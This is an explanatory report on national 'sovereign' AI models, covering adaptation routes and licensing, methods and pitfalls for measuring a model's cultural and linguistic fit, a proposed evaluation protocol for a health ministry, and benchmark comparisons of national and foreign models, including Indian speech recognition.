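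Access to good documents can matter more than a better model. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred the Thomson system, which could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, to OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. The preference was clear on legal questions, but results on general questions were close and mixed. Some of the advantage probably came from the retrained model, but the gap was widest where the databases were most useful.

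The method works badly if the model knows the language poorly, because it may misread the passages or answer clumsily. An inefficient tokeniser makes this worse by reducing how much text the model can read at once. Somide calculates that a limit of 128,000 tokens allows about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic, including the conversation so far. Documents also help only with questions they cover. If a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a brother, the search may find nothing, and the model will rely on what it learned from foreign text.

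### What stays foreign

Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their claim to sovereignty. They had no control over the text used to train the original Qwen model, they still depend on others for chips, and they could not easily change the model's basic design. But they argue that once a developer has built several generations of models, each based on the last, the fact that the first came from elsewhere will hardly matter.

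This argument is good on control but less convincing on quality, because if foreign base models improve faster than the developer's own line, the developer will have to start again from a newer foreign model or fall behind. Chen and colleagues also mention early research suggesting that some properties from pretraining may be hard to change later.

A developer who switches to a new base model can reuse the local documents, fine-tuning examples and tests, but has to repeat the training because the changed weights don't transfer, and usually has to redo any added tokens. The original model's licence may also still apply to the adapted model. Licences range from allowing almost any use to forbidding commercial use, so a ministry should read the terms before paying for the training.

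The table assumes that the country imports its chips and has downloaded the weights of any open model it uses.

| Route | Chips | Base weights | Licence | Inherited values | Future updates | Sovereignty claim it can satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | Foreign; a large model needs thousands | None | None on the weights, though some data may carry terms | Those in foreign text and synthetic data | The country can make its own, if it can get chips | Control over the model and the ability to replace it; a say over language and culture from the start |
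| Continued pretraining of an open model | Foreign; far fewer for training | Foreign in origin, held locally | The base developer's | Many, though local text can weaken them | A better base depends on foreign developers, and the training must be repeated | Day-to-day control; a say over how the model learns the language |
| Fine-tuning an open model | Foreign; few for training, more for daily use | Foreign in origin, held locally | The base developer's | Most background assumptions; manners and some opinions can change | A better base depends on foreign developers, but repeating the training is cheap | Day-to-day control; a say over how the model answers |
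| Unchanged open model with local documents | Foreign; needed only for daily use | Entirely foreign, held locally | The developer's | Nearly all, except where documents or instructions override them | A better model depends on foreign developers, but swapping it in is easy | Control over the service and its documents; the ability to switch models |
| Unchanged closed model with local documents | The supplier's | Entirely foreign, held by the supplier | The supplier's terms of service, which it may change | Nearly all, except where documents or instructions override them | The supplier decides when to change or withdraw the model | Authority over the stored documents, but not full control of passages sent abroad; the ability to switch if the software works with other models |

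## How can a model's fit to a culture be measured?

A government that has paid to adapt a model needs to know whether the result suits its country better than the original did. Fit covers four things: command of the language, cultural knowledge, cultural alignment and usefulness in local tasks. Developers often combine these into a single score, which hides the differences between them. A model that writes flawless Indonesian can still fail to answer basic questions about Indonesian weddings. Even if it can describe what a Javanese family expects of a wedding, it can give the couple advice that ignores those expectations.

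### Four properties and a test of each

*Command of the language* means understanding and writing it correctly and naturally. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of tests from AI Singapore, which also develops the SEA-LION models. One part, LINDSEA, consists of Indonesian and Tamil sentences that linguists and native speakers wrote by hand to test particular points of grammar and implied meaning. In an invented example, a model has to choose between *Saya bukan guru* and *Saya tidak guru* as the Indonesian for "I am not a teacher". The first is correct because *bukan* negates nouns, while *tidak* negates verbs and adjectives. A model that has learned this rule can choose correctly without knowing anything about Indonesian schools.

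A model's *cultural knowledge* is its ability to correctly answer questions about a society's history, customs and daily life. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of daily life with questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

*Cultural alignment* is how closely a model's expressed values and manners match those of a given group. Researchers usually test it with opinion surveys. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ask a model, for example, whether "men make better business executives than women do". Such questions have no answer key, so they compare the model's answers with those of people in each country.

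*Usefulness in local tasks* means that the model helps someone do a job under local conditions. *EuroExec* (2026) tests this with decisions that European executives face. Experts grade each answer with a general scoring guide and a checklist for that task, and then rank all the answers. To take an invented example, a task might ask how a firm in Lyon with 80 employees should close a warehouse, and its checklist might include consulting the works council. A model could write perfect French and still miss this step if its advice were suited to an American firm.

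### Translated and locally written exams

The cheapest way to test a model's knowledge in many languages is to translate an English exam. Developers often use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions, fifty from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western cultures received 86.5% of the culture labels, while African cultures received 1.1%, or roughly four questions in the sample. North America and Europe received 84.9% of the region labels.

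Translation does not remove this content. One group of MMLU questions asks about "moral standards in the US", so a model tested in Amharic still has to answer questions about what Americans consider wrong. A Kenyan developer could teach a model a great deal about Kenya and hardly raise its score. The culturally specific questions also affected how the 14 tested models ranked. Compared with the full sample, rankings changed in 5.7 places on average for those questions and in 3.4 for the neutral ones.

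Translated exams are still useful for testing how well a model handles a language. If a model solves a physics problem in English but fails the same problem in Yoruba, the cause is probably weak Yoruba or a bad translation, and a native speaker can check the translation.

To test a model's local knowledge, researchers collect exams that people wrote for use in their own country. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did this for 44 languages. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, taken from school and university exams, professional certification exams, and licensing tests such as driving tests. About 78% of the questions were previously unpublished, so it is less likely that a model was trained on them.

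The table gives the percentage of questions that each of four models answered correctly when asked in the original language. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Kind of question | Example | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 31B (open weights) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer everywhere | A law of physics | 81.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 70.9 |
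| Answer depends on the country | The voting age | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| Widely documented fact about a place | A major historical event | 86.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument | 75.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| All questions | | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.3 |

The test did not include the strongest commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, so the best current scores are probably higher. Every model scored lower on facts from local sources than on famous facts, by 11 to 23 points for the models in the table. For example, a model that can describe a country's revolution in detail may be much less accurate about its folk music.

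Gemini ranked first overall and in 55 languages. Another model scored higher in the other 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight of those.

Each question in INCLUDE-2.0 also has an English version, which helps to distinguish weak language skills from missing knowledge. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Hausa probably has the fact but handles Hausa poorly. If it fails in both, it probably never learned the fact. As a group, the models did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the questions about local facts. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

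The comparison depends on the translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and humans did not fully check. Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English even on questions with the same answer everywhere, so translation errors may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into the four kinds, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample.

Exams cover little of ordinary life. For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and at least five people from each of 16 countries or regions answered them. A model's short answer counts as correct if any of those people gave it. In 2024 the models tested averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

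Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs and invited other teams to compete. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, already an old model, averaged 59.5% on short answers in the new sets, the same score as the best of the ranked teams. These scores are probably somewhat too low, because an answer counts as correct only if its wording matches a listed answer, after allowing for differences such as accents and word endings. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose this rule because looser matching might treat a croissant and a slice of cake as the same breakfast.

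### Scoring values against a survey

Durmus and colleagues took 2,556 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave each option and the share of people in each country who chose it. They defined similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of numbers, and averaged it over the questions.

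If *P* is the country's answers, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, the distance is

√( ½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*) ),

where each sum runs over the options. The distance is 0 if the country and the model answer identically, and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Suppose 70% of a country's people agree with a statement and 30% disagree, while the model is split 50/50. The average *M* is then 60/40. The country's sum is 0.7 log<sub>2</sub>(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 log<sub>2</sub>(0.3/0.4), or about 0.031, and the model's sum is about 0.029. Half of each adds up to 0.030, whose square root is 0.17, so the similarity is 0.83. The same calculation for other models gives:

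| Model agrees / disagrees | Similarity to a 70/30 country |
| --- | --- |
| 70 / 30 | 1.00 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.83 |
| 30 / 70 | 0.66 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.59 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.30 |

A model scores higher on this measure the more closely its distribution of answers matches the population's. A model that chooses between two answers with equal probability scores far better than one that always gives the majority's answer. Even a model that gives the minority's answer 70% of the time and the majority's 30% scores better than one that always gives the majority's.

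This makes sense if a researcher wants to use the model in place of a survey, because a simulated population should contain dissenters. It makes less sense for a chatbot, because a user who asks one question gets one answer and never sees the other 30%. A measure that counted only agreement with the majority would reverse the ranking, but it would assume that a model should express majority values, which is a political choice.

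A model can also score highly without knowing anything about the country, since the coin-tossing model would do well wherever opinion is fairly evenly divided. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that, on nearly all of six cultural dimensions, models' answers for every country lay close together near the middle of the scale. The study concluded that closeness to survey data was not enough, and devised a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

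Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, whose answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. On average, its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how a Russian would respond, but not when it was asked the questions in Russian. Asking it to answer as a Russian could also exaggerate Russian views. About 31% of Russians in the survey called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable, while the model, answering as a Russian, assigned these options probabilities of 73.9% and 0.5%.

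### How stable are the results?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results reflect the model or the questionnaire. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the format. In some versions they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for a number instead of the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers from different countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

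A less direct test gave similar results. The models chose between job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can produce a striking finding. Another team had made GPT-4o choose between two options and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when Khan and colleagues forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

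They then asked models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries, or 1.94 times with automatically improved prompts. Some of this gap probably arises because national averages are closer together than individuals' answers are. A single Japanese respondent would also differ from the Japanese average. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their design in advance and have others try to overturn the results, but they do not conclude that these evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

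Later studies have measured the noise more carefully. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models in 30 versions that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models.

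Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 points between runs and 0.9 between prompts, while the models differ from one another by 1 point. The ratio of this combined variation to the difference between models is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences the test is meant to detect. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases (42%) where it could be calculated. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a widely used map of national values, about the distance between some countries.

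Nguyen and Ahmad still found a Western lean overall. Every model they could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, was in the half that stresses self-expression. They could not place AceGPT, a model tuned for Arabic, because it refused to answer a question about national pride. But they tested only in English, and most of the models were small, so a large model questioned in Arabic might behave differently.

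A close match on average can also be misleading. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with people in six countries. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and the test sampled its answers repeatedly, it matched average American opinion about as closely as another Western country does. But when it always gave its most probable response, it was further from American opinion than Iran is.

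Libovický also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated in the same way as people's. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the Mistral setup with the best average match, these correlations differed more from Americans' than any two countries' in the study differed from each other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise argues that a representative model must reproduce the correlations between answers as well as the averages.

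### Methods that try to do better

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. The scenarios covered seven topics, such as family and work, and four roles, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour. Changing the topic, role, language or randomness setting could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much more stable than chance would predict. A government could use such a test to say that one model gives more secular answers than another, but not that a model is as secular as Estonians, because nobody has given the scenarios to people.

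The order of the options may also bias the test. In the scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify which option counted towards the score, it was the second one 91.5% of the time, and they kept the order fixed in the main test. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore seem to have strong values. A pilot study found no substantial effect of this kind, but no details of its size survive.

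Other researchers have moved away from survey questions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) asks models to judge whether statements from real debates are true. It does not tell models to act as, say, an Egyptian, because a good imitation would show what the model knows about Egyptians but little about the values in its ordinary answers. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) asks people in nine places which parts of their culture matter most, then checks whether models give those parts similar weight. This partly addresses Susanto and colleagues' complaint that outsiders often choose the topics of international surveys.

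### What a national average hides

Most of these tests treat a country as having one culture. If a country has two equally large regions, and 95% of people in the north agree with a statement but 45% in the south do, the national figure is 70%. A model whose answers split 70/30 scores a perfect 1.00 for the country, but only 0.71 for the north and 0.78 for the south.

People disagree even on simple questions about daily life. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question came, on average, from 3.16 of the five people asked. Surveys have larger samples, but these can still be too small to measure a minority's opinions precisely. The World Values Survey data that Libovický used included 1,200 Czechs. A minority that makes up 3% of the population would account for about 36 of them, so the margin of error on its opinions could be plus or minus 16 percentage points.

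A language can also span several countries. In the extended BLEnD, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 65% of Tamil-language questions about Tamil speakers in Singapore, but only 39% of those about Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka. On the original BLEnD, GPT-4 scored about 32 points lower for North Korea than for South Korea. INCLUDE-2.0 found that asking in Spanish rather than English helped more with questions about Bolivia and Cuba than with questions about Panama and Uruguay. The result of a test labelled "Tamil", "Korean" or "Spanish" could therefore depend heavily on where the questions came from.

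Dialects make scoring harder. In Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 65% on Egypt and 31% on Morocco, but it scored 43% on Morocco when asked in English. The model may know less about Morocco, but Moroccans may also have used different words for common things than the model does.

Diasporas are mostly missing from these tests. BLEnD generally required its respondents to have spent more than half their lives in the country, which makes sense for questions about daily life there, such as what children eat as school snacks. But a Turkish model could have millions of users living in Germany, and their customs and opinions may differ from those of people in Turkey. Whether a test should include them depends on whom the model is for.

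Survey results also go out of date. Attitudes to homosexuality, the subject of one of Nguyen and Ahmad's ten questions, have changed greatly in many countries within a generation. A model that perfectly matches a ten-year-old survey may sound old-fashioned to its users.

### A protocol for assessing a national model

Suppose a health ministry is considering a national model to answer patients' questions. It could proceed as follows.

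1. *Define the users and the tasks.* The ministry lists the people the service must reach, including minorities and recent immigrants, and asks them where local fit matters. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a questionnaire of this kind, which asks people how necessary cultural alignment is for each use of a model. Patients may want it for advice on caring for a dying parent and not care about it for opening hours. The ministry then publishes its tests and the result that would persuade it to adopt the model.

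2. *Choose fair comparisons.* The ministry tests the national model against its unchanged base model, the base model with local documents and instructions, and at least two current frontier models with the same documents. A model trained from scratch has no base, but a similar foreign model can take its place. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares a German model with an Nvidia model of the same design, using identical prompts and settings. The ministry has to run these tests itself, because *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) shows that developers often publish scores on different tests.

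3. *Test language and knowledge separately.* Local doctors and teachers write new questions and keep them private. Each question gets an English version that a person has checked. The ministry reports widely documented facts and facts from local sources separately, and adds mathematics and reading comprehension to see whether adaptation damaged other abilities.

4. *Report values as a range.* Testers vary the wording, tone and order of the options, include a neutral option, and sample each answer dozens of times. They report refusals separately. If the noise on a question exceeds the differences between models, they draw no conclusion from it.

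5. *Have native speakers rate real tasks blind.* Raters see the answers in random order without the models' names. As in *EuroExec*, one of the answers comes from a human expert. The raters should differ in age, region, dialect and education, and the ministry should publish results for each group as well as the average. With 400 independent comparisons the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a 53% preference for the national model would not show that it is better.

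6. *Test safety in the local language.* SEA-HELM checks whether models recognise abusive posts that people originally wrote in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese or Filipino. A health service also needs to know how the model responds to someone who mentions suicide or asks for a dangerous dose. Native speakers should write these messages, including some in dialect, in slang and in a mixture of languages. The testers should also count how often the model refuses harmless questions.

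7. *Repeat the tests after every major update.* A new base model or another round of fine-tuning can change any of the results.

The fifth step is expensive, and using another AI model as the judge may give different results from asking native speakers. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) tested this for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. On a scale from 1 to 5, three native speakers gave average scores between 1.16 and 3.82, while the AI judges' averages ranged from 1.89 to 2.89. On language quality, the AI judges slightly preferred a small GPT-2 model to a version of YandexGPT, but the native speakers rated YandexGPT much higher, at 3.82 against 2.33. AI judges could still help spot obvious failures before people see the answers.

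Measuring a model's fit to a culture requires comparing it with its base model, but a higher score can have other causes. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the larger of two new models scored 63.44 on an updated version of the SEA-HELM test, while the Nvidia model it started from scored 49.30. Some of this large gain may come from general improvement, because the developers also trained the model to imitate a stronger one. AI Singapore created both the model and the test, so an independent test would give a buyer more confidence.

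The ministry should check control separately and never average it with the other results, because a good score for culture cannot make up for a supplier's power to switch the service off. The developer's nationality is not enough to judge control. *COMPASS* (2026), a framework in which a language model grades AI systems, includes an example that gives Mistral 0.8 out of 1 for digital sovereignty in France because it is French, and ChatGPT 0.2 because it is American. By that reasoning, a closed French service whose supplier could cut the ministry off would score higher than a foreign open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers.

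A better check covers jurisdiction, control and the ability to switch, including who holds the weights and who receives conversation records. It should also cover technical dependence that raises costs. For example, SEA-LION-v4.8 has open weights but keeps Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did.

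## Do national models serve their own users better than foreign ones?

National models usually do not serve their users better than the best foreign models at answering questions or searching the web in a major language. Most direct comparisons favour the strongest American models, even on questions about the national model's own country. National models do better against foreign models of similar size, and some are clearly better at recognising speech in languages that large companies have neglected.

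### Ten models, six languages

In October 2025 Chae and colleagues published a test of ten models on 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, from 100 in English to 227 in Thai. The questions came from naturalisation tests, school and civil service exams, and quizzes, and most concerned history, customs and geography. Each model answered every question five times.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, with each model's home score in bold. It leaves out English, where every model scored at least 83%.

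| Model | Developer's country | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | United States | 98.1 | 81.7 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 95.1 |
| Mistral-123B | France | **95.2** | 67.9 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 90.5 | **85.3** | 55.9 | 63.9 | 74.3 |
| HyperClovaX | South Korea | 90.5 | 54.1 | **71.7** | 46.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 81.9 | 45.9 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
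| Ministral-8B | France | **86.7** | 55.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 89.5 | **85.3** | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | South Korea | 69.5 | 53.2 | **44.8** | 38.8 | 45.5 |
| Typhoon, from Llama 3 8B | Thailand | 85.7 | 46.8 | 35.9 | **45.8** | 61.4 |
| Nordic-Llama, from Llama 3 8B | Sweden | 73.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | **61.4** |

GPT-4o came first in every language except Chinese, where both of Alibaba's Qwen2 models beat it. On Korean questions, it led Naver's HyperClovaX by 16 points. With 145 questions, the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

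Typhoon scored 45.8% in Thai, below the 47.1% of its base model. The gap is three questions out of 227, too small to show that the adaptation did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. The questions came from a set of Thai exams that Typhoon's own developers had published. About a fifth tested general subjects such as maths and science, but Typhoon still scored below its base model when Chae and colleagues left those out.

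Fifteen native speakers, two or three for each country, then rated longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. In these answers, the models gave advice about local customs and continued a passage from a well-known novel. The two Norwegian raters gave GPT-4o's advice 5.0 for cultural fit and Nordic-Llama's 1.8. The three Korean raters preferred GPT-4o's advice to HyperClovaX's, by 4.8 to 4.3. They thought HyperClovaX's story fitted Korean culture better, by 4.7 to 4.3, but that difference amounts to a single point from one rater.

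### Does a model's nationality matter?

Chae and colleagues conclude that a domestic origin alone does not guarantee that a model understands the country, and their results support this. The results do not rule out an effect of origin, because the models also differ in size, budget and training data. All the models date from 2024, so their scores are also weak evidence of the gap today.

The Norwegian result is the weakest evidence against national models, because the model came from a Swedish laboratory. Chae and colleagues chose it because it officially supports Norwegian and did better than a Finnish alternative. Its poor score does not show how well a model made in Norway would serve Norwegians.

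Model size also matters a great deal. Among the six models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, the Korean model Exaone did best in Korean, though only by three questions. In a supplementary test, a newer Exaone with 32 billion parameters scored 75.2% in Korean, ahead of HyperClovaX and the American model Llama, which scored 73.0% with 70 billion parameters. Neither Exaone nor Llama reached GPT-4o's score.

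Chae and colleagues also tested directly for a home advantage. The models averaged 77.3% in their home languages and 65.0% in the others. If there were no home advantage, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. But the test did not adjust for some languages' questions being harder than others', and without that adjustment a real advantage is difficult to detect.

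HyperClovaX and Qwen2-7B have similar overall ability, averaging 68.4% and 69.6% across the six languages, but HyperClovaX led by 29 points in Korean and Qwen2-7B led by 31 points in Chinese. Training aimed at the home market therefore seems to have helped both a great deal, though not enough for HyperClovaX to catch GPT-4o. The Chinese figure needs some caution because the small and large Qwen2 models got exactly the same score, possibly because both had seen some of the questions in training. The questions came from a public test that Alibaba used to evaluate its models.

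The best-controlled comparison in the study is between the two adapted models and Llama 3, because all three are the same size and share an origin. Adaptation did not measurably improve scores on the home exams, and Nordic-Llama lost about 15 points in both Korean and Chinese. But even this comparison measures the effect of training rather than nationality, since a Californian company that trained Llama on the same Thai text would presumably have got the same result.

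Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, examined origin more closely with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked questions about each local culture in both the local language and English, and did the same with culturally neutral questions. For each model they calculated

knowledge advantage = (local score − English score on cultural questions) − (local score − English score on neutral questions).

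The subtraction removes the effect of a model's general weakness in the local language. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in Greek than in English on neutral questions, but only 2 points lower on questions about Greece. Its knowledge advantage in Greek is then 8 points. Zhang and colleagues used a scale that also adjusts for question difficulty, and found an advantage for the local language in 98% of cases. Foreign models therefore often have local knowledge that their poor command of the language hides.

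On questions about China, switching from English to Chinese helped six Chinese models much more than it helped foreign ones. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, a Chinese model that answered 60% correctly in English would typically reach about 81% in Chinese, while a foreign model with the same English score would reach about 67%. French and Emirati models also gained more from their home languages than foreign models did, but there were only three French models and two Emirati ones. These results compare each model with its own score in English, so a model that gains a lot from its home language can still score lower than a stronger foreign one.

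Adapting a foreign model had less consistent effects. All five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested handled their target language better than general models did on average. The two Greek models and the Polish model also had a larger knowledge advantage than general models, but the Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one. More training on a language can therefore improve a model's fluency without giving it better access to knowledge about the people who speak it.

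### The newest Korean comparisons

South Korea has the best recent evidence, because it has several large national models and researchers who test them against foreign ones. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains 287 Korean questions that require a model to apply a rule to a case. In the easier questions, one rule is relevant and the model has to judge whether the case meets its conditions. In the harder ones, two or more rules might apply and the model has to decide which one does. An invented example is a sale that two tax rules might cover.

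| Model | One relevant rule (% correct) | Competing rules (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar Open, South Korea | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| A.X K1, South Korea | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| K-EXAONE, South Korea | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5, China (open weights) | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, United States | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, United States | 91.0 | 92.3 |

These figures exaggerate how far behind the Korean models are. Kim and colleagues started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered wrongly, so the test concentrates on their weaknesses. Upstage and SK Telecom have released newer models, Solar Open 2 and A.X K2, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger models than those in the table.

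Kim and colleagues also tested the models with the necessary facts supplied, which is more useful for deciding what to improve. Every model in the table then got at least 83% of the easier questions right, but the models still made more errors on the harder ones. Much of the Korean models' remaining difficulty was therefore in choosing between rules they had been given, and more Korean text alone would probably not fix this.

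The same study gives a reason to be wary of high scores on older tests. Kim and colleagues labelled 7,340 questions from three Korean tests, including CLIcK, which Chae and colleagues had used, and found that 61% needed only recall. A model can do well on such questions and still give poor advice about a rental contract.

Korean and foreign models also differed widely in how well they searched the Korean web. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 problems, written by native speakers, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one, the model has to identify a poet from a question in a 2018 school exam, then find the title of the thirteenth poem in that poet's tenth collection. GPT-5.5 solved 45.7% of the problems, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 30.0%. K-EXAONE, the best Korean model tested, solved 10.3%.

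All the models used the same search service, with up to ten searches per problem. Some stopped too early or sent the search tool faulty requests, so the scores partly reflect general skill with tools. GPT-5.5 also did worse on the Korean web than on the original English version of the test, where it scores 84.4%.

### A national model that wins

Upstage reports in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that its own model, Solar Open 2, averaged 85.4 on nine Korean tests, ahead of China's DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 84.9, GPT-5.4 mini at 80.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69.6. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion, so the comparison between those two is much fairer on size than most.

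Upstage wrote three of the nine tests itself. On the other six, Solar Open 2 averages 83.9, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83.6 and GPT-5.4 mini 83.0, so the lead nearly disappears. Upstage also compared its model with the cheaper American models instead of the best ones. The results still show that a Korean company can match good foreign models of similar size, which the first Solar Open, with an average of 67.0 on the same nine tests, could not do.

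In a blind comparison of 835 turns of Korean conversation, Solar Open 2's answer won 44.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's won 26.6%, with the rest tied. Solar Open 2 led most in honesty, safety and the handling of contested Korean issues, while the two were about equal in usability. This suggests that exam scores miss some of what Korean users gain from a local model, although the evidence comes from the company that sells Solar Open 2.

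The telecoms company KT likewise reports in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* that its model beat all the others it tested on Korean society and culture. KT made one of the tests itself, though with help from Korean studies scholars.

A public model does not necessarily do well either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Switzerland's Apertus scored 38.5% on the exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected in 91 languages. An older Llama model of the same size scored 54.5%, and guessing would give 25%. Some of the people who created the test also helped build Apertus, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation for the low score. Training on over a thousand languages clearly did not give Apertus much knowledge of the places where people speak them. However, the test covers the whole world, so it doesn't show how well Apertus serves the Swiss.

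### Speech and dialects

The clearest win for a regional system is in speech recognition, where India has hundreds of languages that commercial systems do not support. Researchers measure mistakes by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

If someone says ten words and the system gets one wrong and misses another, the rate is 20%. It can exceed 100% if the system adds many words that nobody said.

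*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech model, trained at the Indian Institute of Science, that covers 65 languages and dialects. The model first learned general patterns of speech from more than 28,000 hours of untranscribed recordings of people from 165 districts describing pictures. It then learned to match some of the recordings to the pictures. Only the last stage, after these two, needed transcripts, which matters because 24 of the languages have less than an hour of transcribed speech.

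Across 17 languages, SraVaani's average error rate was 28.4%, compared with 39.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 33.9% for a commercial model from the Indian company Sarvam. The advantage came mainly from smaller languages. In Hindi, SraVaani and Gemini were almost equal.

SraVaani also covers 44 languages and dialects that none of its rivals officially supports. Pulikodan and colleagues reported results for the 32 with at least six minutes of test recordings, and SraVaani made the fewest errors in 30 of them. Its average error rate there was still 50%, so someone dictating a letter would have to correct about half the words. In Garo, a language of north-eastern India, the rate was 9.5%, low enough to be useful.

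The comparison favours SraVaani because many of the test recordings, including all of those for these 44 languages, came from the same project as the training recordings. Two tests on other recordings were less favourable to Indian systems. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) used clinical recordings, and *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) used recordings about farming. The table gives word error rates, so lower is better.

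| Recordings | Language | Indian system | Google system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several public collections | Hindi | SraVaani, 14.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 14.5% |
| Two public collections | Maithili | SraVaani, 27.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 50.0% |
| SraVaani's own source | Garo | SraVaani, 9.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 69.4% |
| Clinical | Hindi | Sarvam, 39.0% | Gemini, 18.5% |
| Clinical | Kannada | Sarvam, 54.4% | Gemini, 35.0% |
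| Farming | Telugu | Sarvam, 46.5% | Speech-to-Text, 33.2% |
| Farming | Odia | Sarvam, 35.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.8% |

Sarvam's narrow win in Odia also depends on how errors are weighted. When farming terms counted for more, Gemini had the lower error rate, at 32.0% against Sarvam's 43.3%. A farmer asking about a pesticide would probably care more about the weighted rate.

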